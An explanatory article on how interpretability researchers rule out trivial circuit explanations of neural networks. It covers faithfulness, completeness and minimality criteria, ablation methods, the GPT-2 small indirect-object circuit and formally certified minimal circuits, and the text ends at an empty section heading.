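# Minimality and necessity criteria for ruling out trivial explanations in neural network interpretability

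## What makes an explanation of a neural network trivial

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. A typical explanation identifies some of the network's internal parts as the ones that produce a certain behaviour, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. Researchers then test the explanation, usually by disabling parts and measuring how the behaviour changes. An explanation that cites every part of the network can pass many of these tests without showing how the network works. Minimality and necessity criteria are meant to rule out such trivial explanations. Roughly, they require that an explanation include only parts it needs and that the behaviour depend on those parts.

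### Parts, circuits and the indirect object task

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. Each layer reads these lists and adds to them. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms each position separately, using many small units called neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also work with learned features, patterns in the network's internal activity that each correspond to one concept.

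A network's computational graph has a node for each part of the network and an arrow wherever one part's output feeds another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and arrows proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. The rest of the graph is the circuit's complement.

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. A simple procedure can find the answer by collecting the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 heads. Some detect the repeated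 name, some turn attention away from it, and a group called name mover heads copies the remaining name to the output.

Their main score for the task is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a language model gives each possible next token before it produces probabilities. The difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it is positive when the model gives the right name the higher logit. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. In a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recommends this kind of score because it cancels out the effect of any part of the model that raises both names' logits equally.

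### Ablation, and a perfect score for nothing

Researchers test what a part of the network contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its signal with something uninformative, and then running the network again. One such part is a name mover head that is writing "Mary" in the sentence above.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This removes the name, but also whatever the head writes on every sentence, which later parts may rely on. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over many sentences built from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". The average still indicates that a name belongs here, but not which one. Resample ablation uses the head's output on just one such sentence, so later parts receive a definite but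 irrelevant signal. One argument for resampling is that it always uses a value the part really produces, while a mean may not be such a value. Rai and colleagues point out that if a part's possible values lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre, which is a value the part never produces.

Ablation can also test a whole circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, run what remains, and compare its score with the full model's. The closer the two scores are, the more faithful the circuit, and researchers call a circuit that scores well sufficient. The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

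If the proposed circuit is all of GPT-2 small, its complement is empty, so there is nothing to ablate. The test run is identical to an ordinary run, and the score is 100%. This explanation takes no work, yet it scores higher than the circuit Wang and colleagues found by tracing heads backwards from the output one step at a time, which got 87%.

Suppose a network has five parts. A adds 2.5 to the logit difference, B adds 1.0, C adds 0.2, D subtracts 0.1, and E adds nothing. The full network has a logit difference of 3.6, and ablating a part removes its contribution.

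| Proposed circuit | Score with the complement ablated | Score with the circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| A, B | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| A, B, E | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 3.6 | 0.0 |

Anyone who wanted to understand this network would choose A and B as the explanation. But the faithfulness scores in the middle column rank that explanation below the one that lists every part. The scores are also the same for A and B as for A, B and E, although E contributes nothing. Critics have made the same complaint about causal scrubbing, a more elaborate test of stated hypotheses.

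A faithful explanation can contain unnecessary parts, but general theories of explanation rule such explanations out. In a stock example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and it shatters. Under the definition of explanation that *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) generalises, "Suzy threw and Billy threw" does not explain the shattering because part of it would be enough, which violates the definition's minimality condition.

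### Three forms of triviality

The most obvious trivial explanation of a neural network cites every part of it. Limiting the number of parts an explanation can cite excludes that list, but not the same explanation written with larger parts. The definition of a computational graph doesn't fix the size of a part, so a node can be a neuron, an attention head, a layer or the entire model. If all of GPT-2 small is one node, the explanation "this part does it" cites only one part. It is also perfectly faithful, and it has no removable parts, since removing its only part removes everything.

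Even in honest work, the choice of unit affects how large a circuit appears. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at each token position. If each head is counted once, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Both figures are correct, but a circuit's reported size means little unless the unit is stated.

An explanation can also be trivial because of the mapping between the network and the algorithm that supposedly describes it. An early philosophical account of computation held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states makes the steps match. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes how a series of "triviality arguments" then persuaded many philosophers that this account was too lax. The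 paper proposes causal abstraction, which also requires the network and the algorithm to respond alike when an experimenter intervenes on them.

That demand is not enough if the mapping can be anything. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that with unrestricted mappings, any network matches any algorithm for the task it solves. The main assumptions are that the network's internal state always identifies which input it received, and that at every layer some state exists that would produce each possible output. These assumptions let a sufficiently flexible mapping work like a lookup table that identifies the input from the state, finds the answer the algorithm requires, and supplies a state that produces that answer.

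The experiments are harder to dismiss than the theorem. For the indirect object task, Sutter and colleagues used an algorithm with one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. They trained a flexible, invertible mapping on the hidden states of the Pythia models, a family of open language models. Then they swapped the mapped step between two sentences and checked whether the network's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. In randomly initialised models, which have learned nothing, the predictions were correct 100% of the time. Those networks cannot have contained the algorithm, so the mapping supplied it.

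One defence is that the theorem shows only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would hold on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues grant this and call the construction a form of extreme overfitting. But they scored their trained mappings on held-out examples, so the defence does not apply to their experimental result.

Allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, excludes some trivial explanations but not all. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. A copy of the model has one extra neuron, which records whether the subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. A mapping can combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or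 plural, at 45 degrees to both. Swapping the combined quantity between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then moves the state along both directions, and the verb can change from "is" to "are". The experiment seems to show that gender controls verb number, although by construction it does not. The paper also reports that a standard search method, using linear mappings, found such spurious features in real models on an agreement task and on two-digit addition.

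### When every part is needed

A large explanation can still be right, because some mechanisms use all their parts. Geiger and colleagues give an example with four binary inputs and three gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. One gate compares the first pair of inputs, another compares the second pair, and the last compares the two results. Flipping the output of either early gate always flips the final answer, whatever the inputs were, so a full explanation has to cite all three gates.

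The explanation of the three gates is informative, even though it looks like a whole-model explanation, because its claim that every gate is needed could have been false. If the system had a fourth gate whose output went nowhere, that claim would fail, even though the circuit made of all four gates would still reproduce the system perfectly. The explanation also includes a description of what each gate computes, which is missing from a single box labelled "the model".

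A trivial explanation would fit equally well whatever the network were doing. Large size is at most a sign of this problem, so a criterion that penalizes size alone will also penalize true accounts of mechanisms that happen to be spread out.

### Why a vacuous explanation must not pass

The stakes are low while explanations stay in research papers, but they rise if somebody uses an explanation as evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a regulator or a company's safety team will approve a model's release only if its developers can show that they understand some behaviour, and it accepts a faithfulness score as proof. The easiest way to pass is then to submit the whole model as the explanation. Nobody would do this so crudely, but a circuit padded with many unnecessary components gets much of the same advantage and is far harder to spot.

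Barez and colleagues list false confidence among the main risks of using interpretability for safety. In their example, a team examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit, when the circuit may lie in the other 70%. They advise auditors to state how much they covered. This is good advice against explanations that leave things out, but an explanation that cites every part of the model has full coverage and is still trivial. An audit that rewards coverage therefore needs a second requirement, such as minimality, that gets harder to meet as parts are added.

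### Two senses of "necessary"

Necessity seems the obvious candidate for that second requirement, but only one of the word's two meanings in this literature helps.

Collective necessity means that ablating the whole circuit at once destroys the behaviour. Most recent papers that report necessity mean this. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the share of performance lost when the whole set is ablated. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts a component, or a collection of components, as necessary if mean ablation drives its score to near zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) runs the complement alone and looks for an accuracy close to zero. The whole-model explanation passes all of these easily, because once everything is gone the behaviour is gone too. The last column of the table above shows it: ablating A and B leaves 0.1, ablating all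 five parts leaves nothing, and the padded circuit ties with the honest one. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) has a measure called "kill", which equals 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate part. The set of all candidates scores exactly 1 by definition. (The paper separately weights its summary scores towards small circuits, which does count against that set.)

Individual necessity means that each part of the circuit is needed under at least one condition. This requirement rules out circuits padded with irrelevant parts. In the made-up network, part E has no effect, whichever other parts are present, so any circuit that contains E fails.

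The words "under some condition" account for redundancy, where two or more parts can each do the same job. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical chains of parts, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablating any one part changes nothing, because the other chain still produces the behaviour. Testing parts one at a time in the intact model would therefore make every part look useless, even though removing them all destroys the behaviour. Ablating one chain first makes each part of the other indispensable, so both chains belong in the explanation.

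This also happens in real networks. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than they expected, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. Judged by that experiment alone, the heads that normally write the answer are not necessary, even as a group.

Testing a part after removing others requires choosing which others to remove first, and the number of possible choices doubles with every part added to the circuit. It also requires deciding how large an effect counts, since removing almost any part of a real network shifts the score slightly. Even a circuit in which each single removal does harm may still contain unnecessary parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a three-part circuit that breaks if any one part is removed, but works again if a particular two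 are removed together.

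## Formal analysis of which standard criteria the whole model passes

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for GPT-2 small against three criteria, which they called faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They did not rely on faithfulness alone because a circuit without the backup name movers could score just as well on it. Researchers still use all three names, though not always with the same meanings. Each criterion is a formula, so we can work out how the whole-model explanation scores without running an experiment.

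### The three formulas

Let M be the full model and C the proposed circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference over many sentences when everything outside C is ablated, so F(M) is the intact model's score. C \ K is the circuit with a set of parts K removed. ∅ is the empty set, so F(∅) is the score when every part is ablated.

Faithfulness requires the gap |F(M) − F(C)| to be small.

Completeness requires |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every set K of parts from the circuit. The analyst removes the same parts from the circuit C and the full model M, then compares their scores under F. If the full model performs much better after the removal, it must contain useful parts that the circuit lacks.

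Minimality requires that, for every part v of the circuit C, some set K of other circuit parts makes |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| large. The analyst removes K from the circuit, then removes v as well, and measures how much the second removal changes the score F.

The minimality formula in the main text of the 2022 paper has a misprint that leaves K out of the first term, though a figure caption has it right. Any padding passes the misprinted version. If v does nothing, F(C \ {v}) equals the full circuit's score, and the analyst can always make F(C \ K) tiny by putting every other part into K, so the difference between the two is large.

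Completeness includes two of the other tests as special cases. With K = ∅ it reduces to faithfulness, as Niels and Iván point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. With K = C it becomes |F(∅) − F(M \ C)|, which is small only if the model without the circuit does no better than a model with everything ablated. If ablating everything removes the behaviour, this condition amounts to collective necessity.

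### The whole model and the empty circuit

If the proposed circuit is the whole model, so that C = M, then the faithfulness gap is |F(M) − F(M)| = 0, and the incompleteness score is |F(M \ K) − F(M \ K)| = 0 for every K. These are the best possible scores, and they hold for any task, ablation method, and network, including a network with random weights.

A real circuit's faithfulness score can change with the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the 26-head circuit with other reasonable ablation methods. Wang and colleagues had measured 87% of the full model's logit difference, but some of these methods gave less than 0% and others more than 100%. The whole model would have scored exactly 100% each time. They also mention that the entire network is trivially optimal for faithfulness and completeness,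 and credit this point to Lee Sharkey, who wanted simplicity as a further criterion.

The whole model also passes collective necessity whenever ablating everything removes the behaviour. It usually does, but van Breda and Acar (2026) found an exception in *Explaining the Explainer*, which studies a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit it. When they replaced the output of every component in the encoder (the half that reads the data) with its average, the correct symbol "sin" was never among the model's top three guesses. For addition, they instead replaced the outputs with values from formulas with other operators, and the correct symbol was still in the top three 99% of the time. By that measure, even the whole encoder isn't collectively necessary for addition.

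Van Breda and Acar call this test completeness, but a circuit that is complete in their sense has passed only the K = C case of the original criterion. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes its circuits as necessary and sufficient because the model still performs its task with only the circuit left and does far worse with the circuit deleted. The whole model also meets both conditions. Chang and Bergen (2025) write in *Bigram Subnetworks* that the full model is technically necessary and sufficient for everything it does, but often not minimal.

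Minimality is different because the two terms in its score don't cancel when C = M. The score is |F(M \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(M \ K)|, which depends on what v does. The whole-model explanation fails if the model contains even one part that never matters, whatever else the analyst has removed.

Minimality can't do the job alone, however, because a circuit with no parts passes it. The criterion applies to every part of the circuit, and the empty circuit has no part that could fail. It does badly on everything else. Its faithfulness gap is |F(M) − F(∅)|, which is the entire behaviour. Its only subset is itself, so its incompleteness score is the same number, and ablating it leaves the model intact, so it isn't collectively necessary either. (Niels and Iván mark the empty circuit as complete in one of their tables, but only because they exclude K = C, and that leaves no K to test.)

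*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) presents completeness and minimality together as ways to encourage simple explanations. This is hard to accept for completeness, since the largest possible circuit always gets a perfect score on it. Adding a part that does harm can lower a circuit's completeness score, but adding everything else as well always removes the penalty.

### Two chains that do the same job

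The words "at least one set K" in the minimality criterion allow for redundancy, as in Wang and colleagues' example of two identical chains, C1 and C2.

Suppose the model has two chains, C1 with parts a1 and a2, and C2 with parts b1 and b2. A chain works only if both its parts are intact. The logit difference is 3 if at least one chain works and 0 otherwise. The model also contains a part, e, whose output affects nothing.

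Removing any single part from this model leaves the score at 3, so by this measure a1 looks as useless as e. Van Breda and Acar test minimality by ablating the circuit's components one at a time. Their test would reject a circuit made of both chains because no single removal lowers its score.

With K = C2, removing b1 and b2 leaves the score at 3 because C1 is intact. Removing a1 then lowers the score to 0, so a1 has a minimality score of 3. The same K works for a2, and K = C1 works for b1 and b2. For a1, K could also be b1 alone, since removing b1 is enough to break the second chain. But if K contains a2, the first chain is already broken and removing a1 changes nothing. In the circuit made of both chains, there are eight possible sets K for a1, and removing a1 changes the score for three of them.

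When the circuit is the whole model, there are 16 possible sets K for e. Removing e doesn't change the score for any of them, so e's minimality score is always zero.

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest incompleteness score | Weakest part's best minimality score | Score left after ablating the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C1 and C2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C1, C2 and e (whole model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
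| Empty circuit | 3 | 3 | no parts | 3 |

C1 alone is perfectly faithful, and each of its parts is needed once C2 is removed. But it fails completeness because it omits C2. Removing K = C1 leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the full model still has C2 and scores 3. Only the circuit with both chains and without e passes every test.

Whether that is the right answer depends on what the explanation is for. A backup part may do nothing until another part fails, but completeness still requires the circuit to include it. Niels and Iván think there are arguments for and against this.

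### How the GPT-2 small circuit did in 2022

The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Wang and colleagues also built a "naïve" circuit with only 13 of the heads, leaving out the backup name movers, the negative name movers (heads that lower the score of the correct name) and a few others. Its gap was 0.1, so it matched the full model more closely, and there was no reason based on faithfulness to include the other 13 heads.

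Completeness at first gave a reason to prefer the 26-head circuit to the naïve one. Wang and colleagues could not check every set of heads K, so they tried removing randomly chosen sets and then whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. Under both kinds of removal, the 26-head circuit's score stayed close to the full model's, while the naïve circuit's fell well below it, as expected of an explanation that leaves out the backup heads.

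Wang and colleagues then searched for the sets K that would do the most damage, building each set one head at a time. At each step they drew ten heads at random from the circuit and added the one whose removal changed the circuit's score most. Some of the resulting sets gave incompleteness scores as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence. The naïve circuit did about equally badly under this search. Completeness must hold for every K, so neither circuit meets it, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs fails the hardest tests. The damaging sets mixed heads from several classes, so they gave little indication of what the circuit was missing.

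All 26 heads passed minimality, but their scores varied widely. The highest score, 1.30, came from one of the heads that detect a repeated name. Removing it after the other two heads in its class lowered the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, a change equal to 37% of the full model's logit difference. The lowest scores came from two backup name movers, at 0.04 each, or about 1%. One of the three main name movers passed even though removing it after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, because the formula counts a change in either direction.

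These results were an achievement for their time, and the paper included a failure it could have left out. But how well they guard against padding depends entirely on what counts as a large minimality score and on who chooses K.

### The choice of K and the threshold

Completeness must hold for every K, while minimality needs only one K per head, so a more thorough search makes completeness harder to pass and minimality easier. Each head in a 26-head circuit has about 33.5 million (2^25) possible sets K. Wang and colleagues mostly removed the other heads of the same class, and made what they call a more careful choice where that didn't show a large enough effect. Searching for K this way is reasonable when the aim is to uncover redundancy. But the scores are averages over a finite sample of sentences, and the largest of many noisy differences will be above zero even for a head that does nothing.

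The criterion also does not compare heads in the circuit with heads outside it. An analyst who finds a minimality score of 1% can't tell from the formula whether a random head would have scored the same. Later tests, such as those in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), address this gap with randomly added connections.

The number of heads that pass in the GPT-2 small circuit depends heavily on the threshold. At 1% of the full logit difference, all 26 heads pass. At 5%, five of the eight backup name movers fail. At 10%, going by the rounded figures in the paper's appendix, 11 heads fail, including two of the three main name movers.

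In the made-up network of five parts from the previous section, only part E had no effect. A 1% threshold would keep A, B, C and D, and a 10% threshold would keep only A and B. Real networks have few parts like E, so the whole model also passes minimality if the threshold is low enough.

Raising the threshold can rule out every explanation. Take a network of 100 parts, each of which adds 0.03 to a total of 3. Every part has a minimality score of 0.03, or 1% of the total, whatever K is. With a threshold of 1%, the whole model passes every criterion, as it should, because the work is spread over all 100 parts. With a threshold of 2%, no part passes. The empty circuit is then the only minimal one, but it isn't faithful, so no explanation meets all the criteria. This is one example of the tension Ayonrinde and Jaburi note between the three criteria, which can't always all be satisfied.

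In current models, ablating attention heads one at a time can miss effects that appear when several are ablated together. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn invented labels from examples in a prompt. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. In Llama-3.2-3B, they ablated 288 heads one at a time. No single ablation changed the margin by more than 0.12, and 271 changed it by 0.03 or less. But ablating 24 of these heads together raised the margin by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. Ablating a different set of 20 lowered it by 0.56, while ablating 20 random heads made no difference.

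Gao and Gao conclude that no single head of these kinds is necessary in the intact network, and they report populations of heads instead of a minimal list. They say they did not run Wang and colleagues' test, which can count a head as necessary once other heads have been removed, so their heads might still pass it. Without that test, the main check on padding is the comparison with random sets of heads, which is stronger evidence than faithfulness alone. In Qwen3-4B, their final circuit of 189 heads had a margin of 0.89 on one type of label, compared with 0.55 for the intact model and −0.64 for a random set. The circuit's advantage over the random set can't come from its size. However, the circuit also has a faithfulness gap, because its margin is higher than the intact model's and |F(M) − F(C)| counts overshooting as an error.

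### Padding that passes minimality

Even with a strict threshold and an honest choice of K, the whole model can pass all three criteria while containing unnecessary parts. Niels and Iván show this with a model that adds the outputs of three parts. One part does the task perfectly by itself, another always outputs −1, and the third always outputs +1. The last two cancel, so the model works just as well without them. But removing only one of them makes the sum wrong, and the model's score drops from 1 to 0.

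Each of the three parts therefore has a minimality score of 1, with no need to remove anything else first. The whole model is also faithful and complete, as it always is. The circuit containing only A passes the same criteria, so they are no reason to prefer the one-part explanation to the three-part one. If the cancellation is inexact and the pair adds a little noise, the full set of parts still counts as minimal, although A alone is then more faithful to the task.

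The result also depends on how the analyst divides the model into parts. If the analyst treats the −1 and +1 parts as one, their combined output is always zero, so removing them changes nothing and the whole model fails minimality, as it should. Splitting that useless part in two makes each half appear necessary. Merging parts can also let a trivial explanation pass, as when the entire model counts as one part.

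Niels and Iván recommend testing the removal of groups of parts as well as single parts, which would detect the pair that cancel each other out. The stronger notions of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* are based on the same idea.

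## Formal analysis of degrees of minimality and the cost of checking them

Two parts that cancel each other out can pass Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, even though the model works just as well without both. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan, defines four degrees of minimality. The two strongest exclude such pairs but take much more computation to check.

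### Four degrees and a network with six parts

All four degrees start from a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, for instance that the circuit's output stays within some tolerance of the full model's. A circuit that passes this test is

- quasi-minimal if it has at least one part whose removal makes it fail;
- locally minimal if removing any single part makes it fail;
- subset-minimal if removing any group of parts, large or small, makes it fail;
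- cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit in the model has fewer parts.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the degrees of minimality with a network that has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six parts. Part v1 copies x2, and parts v2 and v3 each copy x1. Parts v4 and v5 each compute the XOR of x1 and x2. XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Part v6 is always 0. The network outputs the XOR of all six parts.

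Anything XORed with itself gives 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the network outputs x2. Removing a part means leaving it out of the XOR. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x2 for all four inputs. Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 are faithful.

| Degree | Number of circuits that meet it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | 8 | v1 to v5; v1, v2 and v3 |
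| Subset-minimal | 5 | v2 and v4; v1 |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | v1 |

The whole network is quasi-minimal because removing v1 leaves an output of 0. Every faithful circuit here is quasi-minimal, so quasi-minimality, the weakest degree, rules out none of them. In general, the whole model is a quasi-minimal explanation of itself if at least one part is indispensable, no matter how many other parts are idle.

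Local minimality excludes the eight circuits that contain v6, but it accepts cancelling pairs. Removing v2 from the circuit of v1, v2 and v3 leaves x2 ⊕ x1, which is wrong whenever x1 is 1. The same goes for v3. Each part therefore counts as necessary, although the two together do nothing. (The paper presents v1 to v5 as a circuit that meets only the weakest degree. By its own definition that circuit is locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output.)

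Any amount of padding can count as necessary in this way. The paper's appendix describes a network in which one part passes the input to an output node. The output node also takes in any number of pairs of identical parts, adding one member of each pair and subtracting the other. With 1,000 pairs, all 2,002 parts count as necessary, though two are enough to produce the output.

Subset-minimality rules out the pairs, because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is faithful alone. The five surviving circuits are v1 and four that combine a copy of x1 with a copy of x1 ⊕ x2, such as v2 and v4. None of them contains padding, but they describe different computations. In v1 the network copies x2, while in the other four it recovers x2 from x1 and x1 ⊕ x2. Only cardinal minimality picks out v1, solely because it is the smallest circuit.

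All four degrees depend only on how a circuit behaves in isolation, so backup parts count as unnecessary. In the earlier model with two identical chains, the circuit made of both chains isn't even quasi-minimal, because one chain still works after any single removal. Only a circuit made of one chain is subset-minimal, but Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion requires both chains, so no circuit in that model can satisfy both criteria.

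### Searching by removing parts

Hadad and colleagues analyse three algorithms that start from the whole model and remove parts. They measure the computation each algorithm needs by the number of times it has to check faithfulness.

The greedy algorithm goes through the parts once and removes each one if the rest is still faithful. This takes one check per part, or 144 for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. In general, it guarantees only that at least one circuit it reaches during the search is quasi-minimal, because a part it keeps early may become removable later. Suppose three parts contribute 10, 1.5 and −1 to a score of 10.5, and a circuit's score may be off by at most 1. Removing the second part gives 9, which is too low, so the algorithm keeps it. Removing the third gives 11.5, which is within the limit, so the algorithm removes it. Removing the second part would now give 10, which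 is only 0.5 off, but the algorithm doesn't check that part again.

The exhaustive version repeats the pass until no more parts can be removed, so its result is locally minimal. The number of checks grows with the square of the number of parts. If every pass removes only one head, 144 heads take up to 10,440 checks.

Binary search needs far fewer checks, about eight for 144 heads. It puts the parts in a fixed order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit is faithful, it removes more parts, and if not, it puts some back, halving the search range each time. It ends with a faithful circuit and one part whose removal makes that circuit unfaithful, which is all that quasi-minimality requires.

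In the XOR network, the greedy and exhaustive algorithms both remove v6 and get stuck at v1 to v5, whatever order they use. Binary search, going from v1 to v6, first tries removing v1, v2 and v3, then v1 alone. Both checks fail, so it returns all six parts and certifies the whole-model explanation as quasi-minimal. If it goes through the parts in reverse, it returns v1, v2 and v3 instead.

### Monotonicity

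To detect that v2 and v3 are padding, an algorithm has to remove both at once. It could try every group of parts, but there are usually far too many groups to test. This search is unnecessary if the faithfulness test is monotonic, which means that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

Under monotonicity, adding parts to a faithful circuit keeps it faithful, which makes local minimality the same as subset-minimality. If a faithful circuit contains a smaller faithful circuit, we can add the missing parts back until only one is missing, and the result is still faithful. So if no single part can be removed, no group can be either. A part that the greedy algorithm had to keep in a larger circuit is also needed in a smaller one, so one greedy pass is enough to reach subset-minimality.

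The usual faithfulness scores are not monotonic, so adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In the XOR network, v1 is faithful on its own but not together with v2. In GPT-2 small, the naïve 13-head circuit had a smaller faithfulness gap than the 26-head circuit that contains it. If the tolerance is set between those two gaps, the smaller circuit counts as faithful and the larger one does not.

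Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test is monotonic. This test requires the circuit to match the model on every input in some region, whatever values the rest of the model takes from inputs in a region at least as large. The proof also assumes that the parts can take together any values they can take separately. This assumption is strong because a neuron's value depends on the neurons before it. The paper does not show that its networks satisfy the assumption.

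The assumption can also change which circuit is smallest. In the XOR network, v2 and v3 are always equal. If they could take different values when ablated, they would no longer cancel, and v1 alone would no longer be faithful. Every faithful circuit would have to include v1 to v5, and the smallest would contain only those five parts. Here monotonicity makes a subset-minimal circuit easy to find, but only by counting the cancelling pairs as necessary. Adversarial ablation in parameter decomposition also counts such pairs as necessary.

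### Blocking sets

Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that a faithful circuit is the smallest possible. The proof uses blocking sets, which are sets of parts from which every faithful circuit must contain at least one. Under monotonicity, these are exactly the sets whose removal from the full model breaks faithfulness. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest collection containing at least one part from each blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit.

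For example, in the model with two chains, {a1, a2} and {b1, b2}, removing any single part does no harm, so there are no blocking sets of size one. There are four of size two, each with one part from each chain. The smallest sets that share a part with all four blocking sets are the two chains themselves, and neither includes the idle part e.

The algorithm looks for blocking sets of size one, then two, then three. After each round, it computes the smallest collection of components that includes at least one component from every blocking set found so far. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this collection. If the collection is faithful, it is a smallest faithful circuit, and the search can stop. If not, its size is still a lower bound to compare with the size of the circuit found by a greedy search.

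Computing the smallest collection is a well-known hard problem, though existing solvers can often solve it. Finding the blocking sets can take just as much computation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives about half a million sets of up to three heads to try, and the backup name movers suggest that some important sets are larger.

### Certified circuits in small vision models

Hadad and colleagues tested these ideas on four small image networks. Three classify images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, predicts how to steer an aircraft along a runway. They treated neurons as the parts of the MNIST network, and convolutional filters, which detect local image patterns, as the parts of the others.

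The first experiment ran the greedy algorithm on batches of three images, usually 100 batches per network, with two faithfulness tests. One test compared the circuit with the model only on the three images. The other used a verifier, a program that can prove bounds on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. The researchers joined the full network to a copy reduced to the circuit and fed both the same image. The circuit passed only if the verifier proved that the two outputs stayed within the tolerance for every slightly altered version of the images.

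| Network | Number of parts | Average size, images only | Average size, certified | Images-only circuits that passed verification | Average time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits passed, which was guaranteed because the algorithm removed a part only if the removal was verified. The failure rate of the other circuits is more informative. Many of them were small partly because they left out parts needed for slightly different images. The ordinary search took less than a third of a second per circuit.

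Stricter guarantees require larger circuits. When the permitted change to each pixel in the MNIST images rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. For TaxiNet, with a permitted change of 0.01, the average circuit contained 7.9 of the 8 filters. A regulator who asked only for certified faithfulness would often get nearly the entire network as the explanation.

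A second experiment kept the images fixed and varied the complement's values over those the network produces on nearby images. Only 33% of the CIFAR-10 circuits found with mean ablation stayed within the tolerance. The circuits were also large, keeping between 64 and 66 of the 72 filters on average, whether the search used zero ablation, mean ablation or certification.

The third experiment compared the degrees of minimality on 50 single MNIST images, with a test that combined both kinds of robustness. Binary search was the fastest method but left larger circuits than the greedy algorithm. The search for blocking sets was the slowest. In some runs the size of the greedy circuit equaled the lower bound. If the test is monotonic, this proves that the circuit was the smallest possible. The researchers excluded one run in which the test was so easy that the empty circuit passed it.

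These guarantees are real, but they cover very small networks and very narrow behaviours. Each circuit explains how a network responds to one or three images and their near copies, so 100 batches give 100 circuits. Even in a 34-neuron network, the search for blocking sets took thousands of verifier calls per image, spread over 14 parallel workers. In the second CIFAR-10 experiment, 31% of cases timed out during the final robustness check. Verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but according to the paper, transformers remain a major challenge.

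A different kind of guarantee is already available for GPT-2 small. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) certify that a circuit would stay the same if a few of the examples used to find it were changed. They repeatedly delete random examples, rerun an existing search method, and keep only the parts it selects nearly every time. On language tasks, this removed up to 80% of the connections without loss of accuracy. However, the certificate doesn't show that a circuit is minimal, because if the search method always returned the whole model, every part would be certified.

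### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

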